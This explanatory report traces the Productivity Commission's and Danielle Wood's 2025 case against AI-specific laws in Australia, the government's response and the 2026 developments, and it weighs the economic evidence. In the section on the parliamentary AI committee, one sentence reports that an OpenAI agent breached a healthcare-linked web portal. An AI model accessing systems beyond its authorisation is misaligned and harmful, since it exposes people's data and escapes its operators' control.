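# Danielle Wood's public case against AI-specific laws in Australia, 2025

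## What did the Productivity Commission advise, and what was Danielle Wood's part in it?

In 2025 the Productivity Commission advised the Australian Government to pause its planned rules for high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) and to treat AI-specific laws as a last resort. Danielle Wood, who became the Commission's chair in November 2023, defended that advice in public. She is an economist who previously ran the Grattan Institute, a public-policy think tank in Melbourne. The Commission is the government's research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy, and an act of Parliament protects its independence. It holds inquiries, takes public submissions and publishes its findings. It cannot make, amend or enforce rules, and the government is free to ignore its recommendations.

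The Commission's advice came out of a wider concern about slow growth. Australia's productivity grew more slowly in the decade to 2020 than in any other decade in 60 years, and in 2023 the government set out a plan with five pillars to speed it up. In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Commission for an inquiry into each pillar, including one on data and digital technology. Interim reports were due in mid-2025 and final reports within twelve months of the request.

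Chalmers did not mention AI in the terms of reference. The commissioners running the data inquiry chose to put AI regulation first, and they gave their reasons in the interim report, the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), released on 5 August. Countries disagreed about how to regulate AI, industry wanted certainty, and other inquiries were already looking at skills and education. They also pointed to "concerning proposals" for AI regulation in Australia. (By the final report in December they had changed "concerning" to "contemporary".)

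### The mandatory guardrails

The main proposal they had in mind dated from eleven months earlier, in September 2024, when Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' consultation paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). A group of outside AI experts helped the department, according to *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), a notice from the ADM+S Centre, a university research centre with a member in the group. Earlier consultation had persuaded the government that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. The department therefore proposed ten binding duties, called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI.

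A system could count as high-risk because of how people used it. An organisation would have considered how severe and widespread any harm might be to individuals' rights, health, safety and legal position, to particular groups, and to society and the economy. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would have counted as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not.

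The department also proposed putting the guardrails on all general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because nobody can foresee every use of such a model. In its consultation questions, it asked whether a threshold of technical capability would be a better test. The Commission later described the proposal as covering only models above some unspecified threshold, which makes it sound narrower than it was.

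A developer or deployer would have had to publish who was accountable for the system, manage its risks, control the quality and origin of its data, test it before release, monitor it afterwards, and make sure a human could step in. It would also have had to tell people when AI was making decisions about them and give them a way to challenge the result. Other duties were to share information along the supply chain, keep records, and complete a conformity assessment (a check that the system met the other guardrails) before putting the system on the market. Most of this work was meant to be done before anyone had suffered harm.

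The department had not settled on a legal form for the guardrails. Parliament could write them into existing laws, sector by sector. It could pass a framework law containing common definitions and duties, which would have no force until other acts were amended to refer to it. Or it could pass a single AI Act for the whole economy, enforced by an independent regulator. The department thought the sector-by-sector route might be slow and would probably leave gaps. It conceded that an AI Act might duplicate existing obligations, and suggested exempting sectors, such as medical devices, whose own laws were already adequate.

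### The draft recommendations

The Commission's argument relies mostly on the distinction between AI-specific and technology-neutral laws. An AI-specific law regulates AI as a technology, as the European Union's AI Act does. A technology-neutral law forbids or requires an outcome, whatever tool someone uses. Australia's 2024 law against sexual deepfakes, the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act, is technology-neutral despite its name, because it criminalises sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fabricated.

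The Commission wanted the government to try technology-neutral law first, and to find out what existing law could do before trying anything new. Under draft recommendation 1.1, the government would finish, publish and act on its gap analyses, which are reviews of existing laws to find AI harms that those laws do not cover or cannot deal with. Agencies that had not started one would start immediately. Each reviewer would ask how people use AI in the field, how much risk it adds to what exists without it, and whether existing law covers the extra risk, perhaps with clearer guidance or firmer enforcement. If it did not, the reviewer would work out how to change the law.

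The Commission emphasised added risk because it thought few of AI's risks were wholly new. It wanted regulators with expertise in each field to carry out the reviews, and its model was the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The TGA had found its framework largely sound, though some definitions needed work. The health department had also finished a review. The Treasury had not published one on consumer law, and the Attorney-General's Department was still working on copyright.

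In draft recommendation 1.2, the Productivity Commission advised the government to consider AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, for uses of AI where existing frameworks could not be adapted far enough and technology-neutral regulation was not feasible.

In draft recommendation 1.3, the Commission applied that rule to the guardrails. It advised the government to pause all steps to make them mandatory until the reviews were complete, and afterwards to impose them only where neither existing law nor a new technology-neutral law could deal with the harm. The Commission accepted the guardrails as voluntary guidance, which it thought especially useful for small firms, but objected to imposing them on every high-risk use, including uses that other laws already controlled. The TGA had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its own rules, so the maker of an AI medical device would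 have to prove the same things twice. This duplication is a good argument against a carelessly drafted AI Act, but a weaker one against the 2024 proposal, because the department had already suggested exempting those devices.

The Commission called for urgency but gave no deadline for ending the pause, and it described the end point in two ways. The recommendation would end the pause when agencies complete the reviews, but the heading of the same part of the chapter extends it until the reviews are "complete and implemented". The second condition is much harder to meet because it also requires every change to the law that the reviewers find necessary.

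### One harm, taken through the sequence

An employer might buy software that ranks job applicants by their CVs but marks women down because its training data came from a mostly male workforce. The department noted a real case, in which Amazon abandoned a hiring program that favoured men.

Under the guardrails, the vendor and the employer would have had to examine the training data for bias, test the system, tell applicants about it, set up a way to contest its decisions and certify that they had complied, all before the first application arrived.

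Under the Commission's sequence, the agency responsible for discrimination law would first find out how employers use AI hiring tools and how much discrimination the tools add compared with human recruiters, who also discriminate. It would then ask whether existing law covers the harm. The Sex Discrimination Act 1984 appears to, because it forbids employers to discriminate by sex in choosing whom to hire, whether a manager or a program draws up the shortlist.

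Enforcement is harder, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her, or may be unable to show why it ranked her low. The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (December 2025), lists four types of legal gap. AI may create a new harm or make a rare one common; do something that would be illegal for a person, under a law whose wording doesn't make clear whether it applies to AI; make an already illegal harm much more likely; or, as with the hiring tool, make it difficult to establish who is liable.

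A reviewer who found that last gap might start with guidance for employers or more money for enforcement. If that fell short, Parliament could amend discrimination law, for example by spelling out when the vendor shares responsibility with the employer. It could also require employers to check any selection method for discriminatory results, whether it is software, an aptitude test or an interview panel. The government would turn to a rule for AI hiring tools alone only if none of these steps was feasible or worked well enough.

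The Commission gave biased hiring as an example of why it preferred this order. A rule against discrimination applies to every method of choosing staff and will still apply when the technology changes. If the rule covers only AI, it doesn't prevent discrimination by other methods, and it gives employers a reason to avoid AI even where their existing method is no fairer.

The Commission's sequence does not rule out preventive duties, so the two approaches could eventually lead to similar rules. In the meantime, the guardrails would have required someone to look for the bias before applicants met it. During the Commission's pause, applicants would have depended on existing law, which in this case mostly means a complaint after the event. If the review were slow, the delay would harm them.

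### What the final report kept and changed

The interim report drew more than 700 submissions, and the final report is dated 10 December 2025. By then the government had moved away from mandating the guardrails, so the final report dropped draft recommendation 1.3, which had proposed pausing them. It kept recommendation 1.1, on the gap analyses, almost word for word.

Recommendation 1.2 kept the last-resort rule and applied it to the guardrails. The Commission stated that the rule covers economy-wide regulation, and named the EU AI Act and the government's "previous proposal" as examples. It also widened the exception. The draft allowed AI-specific regulation only where technology-neutral regulation was "not feasible", while the final version also allows it where technology-neutral regulation "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". As written, this is a real concession, because a neutral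 law that is possible but weak no longer rules out an AI-specific one. It may not reflect a change of mind, though, since the commissioners had used similar words in the body of the interim report.

In December, the Commission was more open about the limits of technology-neutral rules. It noted that Australia directly regulates the design of imported cars, having judged that neutral rules could not deal well enough with vehicle defects. The Commission also accepted that some AI risks might eventually need AI-specific legislation.

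They nevertheless expanded their criticism of the guardrails. In August they had raised two main concerns: the guardrails would apply to every high-risk use regardless of other laws, and they might cover common chatbots. In December they added that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so "do not directly prevent harm". Testing might well have exposed the bias in the hiring tool, so this criticism goes too far if it means that testing prevents no harm. But a firm could complete every required process and still release a harmful product.

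In their submissions, business and industry groups generally wanted the government to finish the reviews before making any mandatory rules. Unions, child-safety organisations and several AI policy groups argued that AI was moving too fast to wait. The Human Technology Institute proposed a compromise, in which a quick, high-level gap analysis would guide reform of the most important existing laws while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission rejected this because the guardrails proposed in 2024 had been designed without the reviews, and nobody could say how they would fit with other laws. This was a clearer reason to redesign the guardrails than to stop work on them, since the drafters could have used the reviewers' findings as they came in.

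The Commission also moved away from an option it had raised in August, a copyright exception for training AI models, and recommended three years of monitoring instead.

### Who spoke for the advice

Stephen King and Julie Abramson, not Wood, ran this inquiry as its two commissioners and submitted the final report to Chalmers under their own names.

King and Abramson also represented the Commission at the launch of the interim report. In the announcement of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), which included an estimate that AI would add more than $116 billion to economic activity over a decade, King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI "could see Australia fall behind the curve". Abramson, the only other person quoted, spoke about privacy and financial reporting. The next day, both commissioners were the guests on the Productivity Commission's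 *Episode 7* (2025), a podcast about the report. The "behind the curve" warning that appeared in press coverage on 5 and 6 August therefore came from King, not Wood.

The Commission had also held this position before the inquiry. On 1 February 2024, seven months before the guardrails paper, it released three research papers under the title *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024). King presented those as well, and the trade publication Startup Daily summed up their message in its headline, *The Productivity Commission wants a light touch on AI regulation* (2024). That May, the Commission drew on its recent research in a submission to a Senate committee, *Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), and argued that regulation should enable the adoption of AI, "not stifle it".

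The position is Wood's in the sense that she chaired the Commission throughout and argued for the position under her own name. The detailed recommendations came from King, Abramson and their staff.

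## What did Wood say in 2025, and what did the government do?

Most of Wood's recorded comments on AI rules in 2025 come from one speech she gave on 18 August. Her earlier remarks were brief and mild. The first came in Wood's *Five topics for the Productivity Roundtable* (2025), an article the Sydney Morning Herald published on 9 July. It set out what she would raise at the Economic Reform Roundtable, a closed meeting on productivity, resilience and the budget that Chalmers was to host in August. AI was the first of her five topics, ahead of red tape, skills, the care economy and tax. She wrote that Australia was slow to adopt AI on some measures, and that rules "in everything from privacy to industrial relations" should deal with the risks "without putting unnecessary roadblocks in front of business adoption". She did not mention the guardrails or an AI Act. Supporters of the guardrails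 could have agreed with her, since they thought the guardrails were necessary.

On 24 July Wood was the guest on a Productivity Commission podcast, *Growth mindset* (2025), about why productivity had stalled and how to revive it. The published description doesn't mention AI rules. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons also interviewed her for a podcast series. The interview, *Australia's productivity challenge*, is undated, but its page links to the August interim reports. The firm's summary says Wood favours a "balanced regulatory framework" that encourages adoption while managing the risks. That wording is the firm's, and it would fit almost any position in the debate.

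### The Press Club speech

Wood spoke at the National Press Club in Canberra the day before the roundtable opened. Her *Growth mindset* (2025) is mostly about economic growth in general, and a small part covers AI.

She began with what she called Australia's generational bargain, the expectation that each generation will live better than the last. People born in the 1990s were the first not to earn more than those born a decade earlier. Slow growth had some structural causes, such as flat business investment, but Wood also blamed governments for making growth a lower priority. Her main evidence was "regulatory creep", the build-up of rules when governments feel they must "do something" about every new problem. Someone opening a café in Brisbane faces a 31-step questionnaire about approvals and licences. New South Wales takes more than nine years, on average, to approve a wind project.

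Simpler processes would fix part of this. The rest, she argued, comes from conflicts between goals. Heritage rules preserve the look of a neighbourhood but make housing scarcer and more expensive, and governments pay more for infrastructure when they insist on buying from local firms. Wood wanted ministers to consider the harm to growth every time and argue about it openly, so that nobody trades away the benefits of growth "quietly or lightly", though she did not argue that growth should always take priority.

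She turned to AI when discussing the third of the Commission's five reports, on data and digital technology, which she expected to matter most for productivity in the coming years. Australia, she said, "must not regulate our way out of this opportunity". She opposed "a new and overarching regulatory framework for AI", arguing that most of the harms were old ones that existing laws covered. Officials were already looking for gaps in those laws, and she wanted them to do this urgently, rather than regulate the technology broadly. She said broad regulation overseas had reduced innovation, digital jobs and investment, but none of the speech's 30 footnotes is for this claim.

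Near the end she gave a second reason, arguing that governments should set the outcome they want and leave the method open because nobody knows what solutions workers and businesses will come up with. One of her examples was "avoiding technology-specific laws on AI".

By Wood's own standard, the AI passage is thinner than the rest of the speech. She named what the country gains and gives up with heritage and procurement rules. With AI, she named the drawbacks of regulating but left out the harm people may suffer before officials find gaps in the law and Parliament closes them. That omission is justified only if existing laws catch most of the harm, so her case in the speech depends more on that claim than on the growth mindset.

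She also did not mention the guardrails, the proposed pause or the last-resort exception, so her audience heard a blunter position than the one the Commission had published two weeks earlier. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that the Commission wanted the government to "abandon any plans" for AI-specific laws, although the Commission had asked for a pause.

### Copyright and sovereign AI

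At the Press Club, Wood also had to defend the idea of a copyright exception for text and data mining, which had angered writers, musicians and artists. The Commission had asked for views on it in the interim report. Text and data mining means running software over large collections of text, images or other data to find patterns. It includes training a language model, which involves copying the works. Australian law already has "fair dealing" exceptions, which let people use copyrighted work without permission for certain purposes, such as criticism and news reporting. The new exception would have let companies in Australia train models on copyrighted work without asking or paying the owners.

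The Commission had not recommended the exception, and Wood stressed that it was one of several options. She thought the critics had missed the context, which was that Australia was in "the worst of possible worlds", Information Age reported. Companies overseas already train models on Australian books and music. The law of the country that hosts the model determines whether they may do so, so no change to Australian copyright law could stop them. Meanwhile, anyone who wants to build a model in Australia faces unclear law and possibly very high costs in negotiating with copyright owners. On this view, the law holds back the local industry while giving creators almost no protection.

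It's a good argument about the local industry, but it offers creators very little. If Australian law can't reach companies overseas, an exception at home would not bring in any money from them, and it would stop creators from charging local developers, the only ones they still could. The Copyright Agency, which collects royalties for thousands of copyright holders, wanted the government to set up a compensation scheme instead, according to the Guardian. The unions also wanted payment.

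The Commission later settled on three years of monitoring. King told the Guardian that copyright was "a great example of where Australia needs to sit back".

Wood was less enthusiastic about sovereign AI, meaning models and computing infrastructure that a country builds and controls for itself. She was not persuaded that the government needed to support it and thought it made more sense to acquire the technology from elsewhere, Riley reported in *News Wrap*, a column for the trade publication InnovationAus. This is consistent with her answer on copyright, since she was willing to remove a legal obstacle for Australian developers but saw no case for giving them public support.

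### Behind closed doors

About 30 people met in the Cabinet room for the Economic Reform Roundtable from 19 to 21 August, and Wood opened the second day. Before asking journalists to leave, Chalmers praised the Commission in *Opening remarks, Economic Reform Roundtable day 2* (2025) for reducing the problem to three points: regulate with growth in mind, look to new ideas and technologies, and accept that progress takes time.

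Treasury's *Annotated agenda for attendees* (2025) gave Wood 20 minutes, from 8.10 to 8.30 am, to present "Productivity and reform". The Guardian obtained the slides. According to its article *AI Doom, Nature Laws, and Solving the Housing Problem* (2025), Wood blamed slow productivity growth on a weaker boost from technology, low investment, a less dynamic economy and governments' loss of interest in reform. She then went through the Commission's five reports and called for smarter regulation of housing and green energy. The Guardian also reported her estimate of what AI might add to incomes, but nothing from her on AI laws. No published account shows her repeating the argument of her Press Club speech in this presentation.

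A session that afternoon, titled "AI and innovation", ran from 2.50 to 5.10 pm. Treasury invited participants to raise "regulatory settings", infrastructure and adoption. Treasury's seating plan put Wood at the table with Tim Ayres, the industry minister; Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council of Australia; and Sally McManus, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU).

Steven Kennedy, who heads the prime minister's department, told the three-day meeting that the government had tried to stop public servants from using their own AI accounts for work. "And we can't," he said, according to Middleton in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (2026), an essay for the magazine Inside Story. One participant who had been struggling with data security was taken aback that personal accounts were used anywhere near government information.

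The ACTU had come to the roundtable with the position furthest from Wood's. It wanted an AI Act and a legal requirement that employers consult their staff before bringing AI into a workplace. Business groups had attacked it hard beforehand. One statement, quoted in techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*, claimed the support of nearly 30 industry groups for the Commission's approach and accused the ACTU of trying to cut Australia off from technological change. McManus took a milder position than that when she spoke to reporters during the roundtable. She said she did not want to over-regulate AI, but that it "may also just boost profits", and that people would trust it more if they had a say in how employers used it.

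Late on the Wednesday, McManus and Farquhar agreed to try to work out a way of paying creators whose work is used to train AI, as SBS News reported in *Housing, environment and AI*. McManus described the agreement to reporters the next day as a breakthrough, though they did not yet have a payment model. Still, the tech industry's lobby was now discussing payment, two days after Wood had defended asking about an exception that would have made payment unnecessary.

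The argument over an AI Act remained unsettled. In *Press conference, Canberra* (2025), Chalmers said on 21 August that people had moved "a little bit closer together" on AI but had not reached a unanimous view. He named AI as a national priority, one of ten directions for reform. He said the government would do a gap analysis to find out "whether we can meet our objectives with existing legislation" or whether it needed a single overarching bill.

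Like the Commission, Chalmers wanted gap analyses first, but he presented existing law and a single AI Act as two open possibilities, whereas the Commission treated AI-specific law as a last resort. ABC News reported the choice as one between the Act that unions wanted and a "less invasive" plan to close gaps. Riley thought the new analysis would continue work that officials had already spent two years on under Husic, and that Labor had merely postponed its internal fight.

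### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan in December 2025, less than four months later. The plan did not propose an AI Act, and the guardrails stayed voluntary. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), summed up the government's position as reliance on existing technology-neutral laws and voluntary guidance, including a 2024 safety standard and 2025 advice on adoption.

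The government ended up taking the position Wood wanted on the central question, but how much she influenced it is harder to say. Information Age had reported in August that ministers were moving away from an AI Act after the Commission's comments, which suggests some influence. But Husic, who had proposed the guardrails, was no longer the minister, and Riley wrote that same week that the proposals had already "disappeared from view". Middleton describes a broader shift in the government's public stance over two years, from notable caution to enthusiasm. The Commission may have given ministers a respectable reason to do something they were already inclined to do.

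### A different kind of AI law in 2026

Wood still held this view in mid-2026, when she gave a long interview to the podcaster Joseph Walker. His summary of *What Transformative AI Could Mean for Australia* includes her reasons for thinking Australia should not follow the European Union in passing an AI Act.

On 15 July 2026, the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI-specific law, though not the one Wood had argued against. In the speech *AI in Australia's interests*, he promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". They would build on non-binding expectations for data centres that the government had issued in March. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and pay for any extra water infrastructure they need. In a media release of the same name,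 Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described the result as one framework for "large data centres and AI training". Albanese also set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work.

These are rules about where and how companies build and train AI. Nothing Albanese described would make an employer test hiring software for bias, whereas the 2024 guardrails would have. He also said the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because that could drive investment away, which is close to Wood's argument.

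Albanese disagreed with Wood on other points. Wood had seen no need for public support of sovereign AI. Albanese wanted Australians to design and build the technology at home, and warned that a country "always dependent on someone else, somewhere else" would always be vulnerable. On copyright, he said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, and that anything less was "theft". He also argued that Australia can set terms for AI companies before they build because they want its land and energy, a source of leverage that Wood had not mentioned in her answer at the Press Club. This gives creators leverage over companies that come to Australia, but not over those that train elsewhere. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin still counted copyright reform as unresolved in *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data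 centres* (2026).

The Commission welcomed the speech. King, in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (2026), called it a landmark and concluded from it that AI "cannot be treated as a single issue", because data centres, model training and everyday use raise different problems. That fairly describes the rules Albanese proposed, and it fits the Commission's objection to one law for every use of AI. It fits less well with Albanese's own account of the plan, in which the government had so far handled AI issue by issue and sector by sector and now needed a coordinated approach. Under a strict reading of the Commission's last-resort rule, it is also unclear why a law on power and water should apply to AI data centres and not to every large industrial user.

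Labor was divided over the plan. Middleton reports that some in the party wanted to minimise regulation and offer legal exemptions to attract leading AI companies, while others "were more inclined to put the whole thing in a box". The SBS News headline *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) gives an idea of the mood.

Albanese planned to seek state and territory leaders' agreement at a National Cabinet meeting in August. In September his department was still asking the public for views on AI training and large data centres (PM&C, *Getting it right*, 2026).

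By then Parliament had its own inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which it set up in August with members from both major parties. In October the committee sent Albanese a letter with early advice. An OpenAI agent had breached a web portal linked to the healthcare system in June, and the breach was not disclosed until September. The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. An OpenAI executive told the inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting of incidents like the breach. The government faced accusations of vetting the committee's letter, as the Queenslander reported in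 *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026).

Both safety proposals would put duties on developers before any harm occurs, which makes them more like the 2024 guardrails than like anything the Commission recommended. The committee went further in its final report in November, which made more than 40 recommendations, including payments to copyright holders and a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (2026). According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee also supported building data centres and training advanced models in Australia, with some computing capacity reserved for domestic use and conditions on the companies that do the training.

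The government does not have to accept any of this. At the start of December 2026, it had not introduced a bill for its own standards, but it plans to do so in early 2027.

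## Would AI-specific laws slow adoption and productivity, as Wood argued?

Wood's economic argument begins with the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes production across most of the economy. In her Press Club speech, she compared it to electricity, the internal combustion engine and the internet. Australia imports much of its AI, so most of the benefit would come from ordinary firms using the technology, not from the few that build it. Rules aimed at AI make it more expensive to use because a firm has to test, document and certify its system, and may have to do so twice if another law already covers the same risk. Some firms will then wait or keep their old methods, and the economy will grow more slowly than it could have.

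The claim that adopting AI would raise productivity is easy to accept. The Productivity Commission noted in its interim report that information technology added up to 0.3 percentage points to Australia's annual growth in the late 1990s, and that the internet and mobile phones raised output per person by about 3% between 2004 and 2014. Whether AI-specific laws would slow productivity depends on how much adoption they would prevent. The Commission estimated AI's economic value, but not the effect of such laws on adoption.

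### How the Commission got to $116 billion

The Commission started from a 2025 paper by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who is sceptical of large claims for AI. Acemoglu multiplied the share of economic activity that AI will affect by the average gain in the affected tasks. The result is the rise in multifactor productivity, which is output growth that more labour or capital doesn't explain. The Commission kept his method but changed two of the inputs.

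| | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in affected tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Multifactor productivity gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which assumed 2022 computing prices and a separate system for each firm. The Commission expected prices to keep falling, so that half of these custom systems would pay for themselves within the decade. It also expected many firms to buy a ready-made product, and assumed that doing so would pay for itself in 90% of cases. It gave the two figures equal weight, for an average of 70%.

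To estimate the gain per task, Acemoglu and the Commission both used experiments in which AI reduced the labour needed by 27%, and lowered that to 21.5% because some tasks are harder. Acemoglu assumed AI saves only labour, which accounts for a little over half of costs. The Commission thought half of all uses would save capital too. For example, if eight programmers can do the work of ten, the firm also needs fewer laptops and desks.

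The Commission converted the 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity to a gain in labour productivity (the value of output per hour worked) by dividing it by labour's share of income, 0.53. The result is higher, about 4.3%, because firms invest more when better technology makes their capital more productive. In an economy of $2.67 trillion, that is about $116 billion.

The $4,300 in Wood's speech is per person, though some accounts say it is per worker. The interim report gives it "per capita", and $116 billion divided by about 27 million people is roughly $4,300. The final report gives $4,400, from the same $116 billion. Only a little over half the population has a job, so a figure per worker would be nearly twice as high. The $4,300 is a share of national output, not a pay rise, and some of that output goes to profits.

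The $4,300 is the annual gain once the full effect has arrived, around the end of the decade, because the Commission calculated it as 4.3% of a single year's output. Wood called it $4,300 a year "over that period", which sounds as though people would get it from the first year.

Spread over ten years, 4.3% is about 0.4% a year. Wood put the long-run average for productivity growth at 1.6% a year, and said that growth in the past decade was less than a quarter of the 60-year average, which implies roughly 0.3%. On this estimate, AI would more than double recent growth but still leave it at about half the long-run average. Wood told the Press Club that no single reform could restore that average.

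Other researchers' estimates of the gain in multifactor productivity over the decade range from Acemoglu's 0.5% to 13%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got the highest figure by comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions, and 6.8% when they instead added up the gains from individual tasks. The Productivity Commission considered gains above 2.3% likely, but stressed the uncertainty. Its final report added a low case, in which a gain of 0.5% would be worth about $26 billion.

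The 2.3% is probably too low. Most of the experiments behind it used much weaker models than today's, as the Commission acknowledged, and its method leaves out new products and faster scientific research. But slow uptake, weak competition, or displaced workers moving into less productive industries could reduce the actual gain.

Most of the gap between the Commission's estimate and Acemoglu's comes from adoption. Changing that input alone would have raised Acemoglu's 0.53% to 1.6%, while changing only the gain per task would have raised it to about 0.75%. This supports Wood's argument, because it implies that slowing adoption would cause large economic losses. By the Commission's arithmetic, a law that cut adoption from 70% to 60% would cost the country about $17 billion a year by the end of the decade. That figure is only an illustration, because the Commission derived its 70% from computing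 prices and the economics of ready-made software and did not account for regulation.

### How much would a law cost?

The $116 billion is the estimated gain from AI, not the loss from an AI law. In both reports, the Commission acknowledges that it could not directly estimate the effect of its AI reforms and used the gain from AI as a benchmark instead. In the speech, Wood went straight from the $4,300 to her warning about regulating the opportunity away. A listener could easily have concluded that the whole sum was at stake, which would be true only if an AI Act stopped Australians from using AI at all.

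The Productivity Commission estimated the effects of some other reforms. Wood told the Press Club that its proposed company tax changes would add $14.6 billion to output, and the Commission valued its data proposals at about $13 billion a year. It had no such estimate for its advice on AI rules, although Chalmers had asked for measurable benefits where possible.

The Commission also estimated that complying with the Privacy Act costs a total of about $2 billion a year for the 10,000 or so firms that hold personal information and have a turnover of at least $50 million. The estimate is very rough. It takes costs from an international survey of privacy professionals and divides them by five, a number the Commission called "somewhat arbitrary", because the survey over-represented firms with unusually high privacy costs. It also leaves out some 267,000 smaller firms. Still, if the mandatory guardrails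 had cost large firms about as much, the bill would have been less than 2% of $116 billion. Wood's argument therefore depends on a much larger indirect loss from firms that give up on AI or never try it.

A loss on that scale is hard to believe for everyday office work. The Commission said a premium chatbot costs around $40 a month, while a 1% rise in the average worker's productivity is worth $150 a month. Given that margin, compliance would have to be very expensive before a firm cancelled its subscription. The developer would also bear part of the compliance cost and could spread it over all its customers.

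Wood's argument is stronger for high-risk uses, such as hiring or diagnosis, where the firm using the AI would have had duties of its own. It is also stronger for small firms, since a risk plan costs about as much to write for ten employees as for a thousand. A foreign developer might also decide that a market of 27 million people wasn't worth a separate certificate. The Commission had this kind of problem in mind when it advised Australia to be a "regulation taker", keeping its rules consistent with those of larger economies. However, this is an argument against rules that differ from those elsewhere, since a developer that already complied with the EU's AI Act would find it fairly cheap to comply with a matching Australian law.

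### The evidence from European privacy law

Wood said, without a footnote, that regulation overseas had reduced innovation, jobs and investment. She is very unlikely to have meant the EU's AI Act, because its main duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026, a year after the speech. The closest match in the Productivity Commission's work is a summary of research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in 2018.

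Several of the studies compare Europe with the United States before and after the law. If the two would otherwise have followed the same path, any gap that opens afterwards is the law's effect. Jia and colleagues found that venture investment in European technology firms fell by 24% relative to the United States. Demirer and colleagues found that European firms stored 26% less data. Koski and Valmari found that the profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points.

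Janssen and colleagues found that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. Blind and colleagues found that companies shifted from radical innovations towards small improvements. An industry survey put the average cost of the transition at more than US$3 million for firms with at least 5,000 employees. Another found that the burden was proportionally heavier for small firms.

The Productivity Commission noted that most of the studies cover only the first few years, and that firms may have adapted since. It also noted that changes in market concentration may explain part of the effect, and that a comparison with the United States may understate the damage because many American firms had to comply with the GDPR too. The summary has figures for innovation and investment but none for jobs, so Wood's claim about jobs has less support.

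The GDPR findings are decent evidence that a badly designed digital law can do real economic harm. They are weaker evidence about AI laws, partly because the GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, including banks and dentists, while the guardrails would not have applied to most ordinary software.

These studies also leave out the law's benefits. A law meant to stop companies from hoarding personal data should reduce the amount they store, so some of that 26% reduction is an intended effect. Some of the missing apps would have been useful, but others may have depended on collecting data that users would not knowingly have shared.

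The larger problem for Wood's argument is that the GDPR isn't a technology-specific law. It applies to personal data whether a company uses AI, an ordinary database or a paper filing system. So the research can't show that AI-specific laws cost more than technology-neutral ones, which is the comparison the Commission's advice depends on. If anything, it shows that a neutral law can be very expensive too. It better supports the Commission's complaint about rules that prescribe processes, because the GDPR prescribes many, as the guardrails would have done. That would be a reason to write simpler duties into either kind of law.

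### Uncertainty, trust and skills

Firms also hold back when they don't know what the rules will be, and the Commission's evidence on this partly undermines its own advice. It quoted three businesses or business groups as evidence that the threat of regulation was deterring investment. The Australian Information Industry Association, which preferred to rely on existing law, complained of a "wait-and-see" effect while the government left its legislation unfinished. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know the timetable for the guardrails, who would be liable and what would count as high-risk. Montu, a healthcare company, feared that the government would go too far, but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". Clear rules, passed quickly, would have dealt with much of this uncertainty, unlike a pause with no end date.

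Wood could answer, as the Commission did, that a new law is itself uncertain until the courts have interpreted it. The Commission instead proposed that the government publicly commit to using AI-specific law only as a last resort, so that firms could stop worrying about a broad one. That would remove one worry, but a hospital still would not know who is liable when an AI tool it bought harms a patient. Treasury's review of consumer law found that even the definition of "manufacturer" may need amending before the duties of firms along the AI supply chain are clear.

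The Human Technology Institute's proposal to work on existing laws and the guardrails together might have settled both questions sooner. The commitment would also have been hard to rely on, because the government moved close to the Commission's position in December 2025, but within a year a parliamentary committee recommended a new safety regulator.

Low public trust may hold back adoption too, in which case regulation could speed it up. The Commission accepted in principle that consistent regulation can build trust, and that trust makes businesses more willing to invest. Stanford University's AI Index ranks Australians among the people least optimistic about AI, along with Americans, Germans and the British. But the United States also attracts by far the most AI investment, so a wary public doesn't prevent a boom. Wood could add that enforcing existing laws would build trust as well as a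 new law would, though that depends on how well the existing laws cover AI's harms.

The best-supported objection is that adoption depends at least as much on skills, money and management as on light rules. Individual Australians seem to use AI about as much as people in similar countries, but businesses lag behind. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission found it difficult to know whether worries about regulation had reduced investment. By December it was more confident that businesses were lagging but still unsure how much policy contributed, and suggested that Australia's generally low business investment might be part of the reason.

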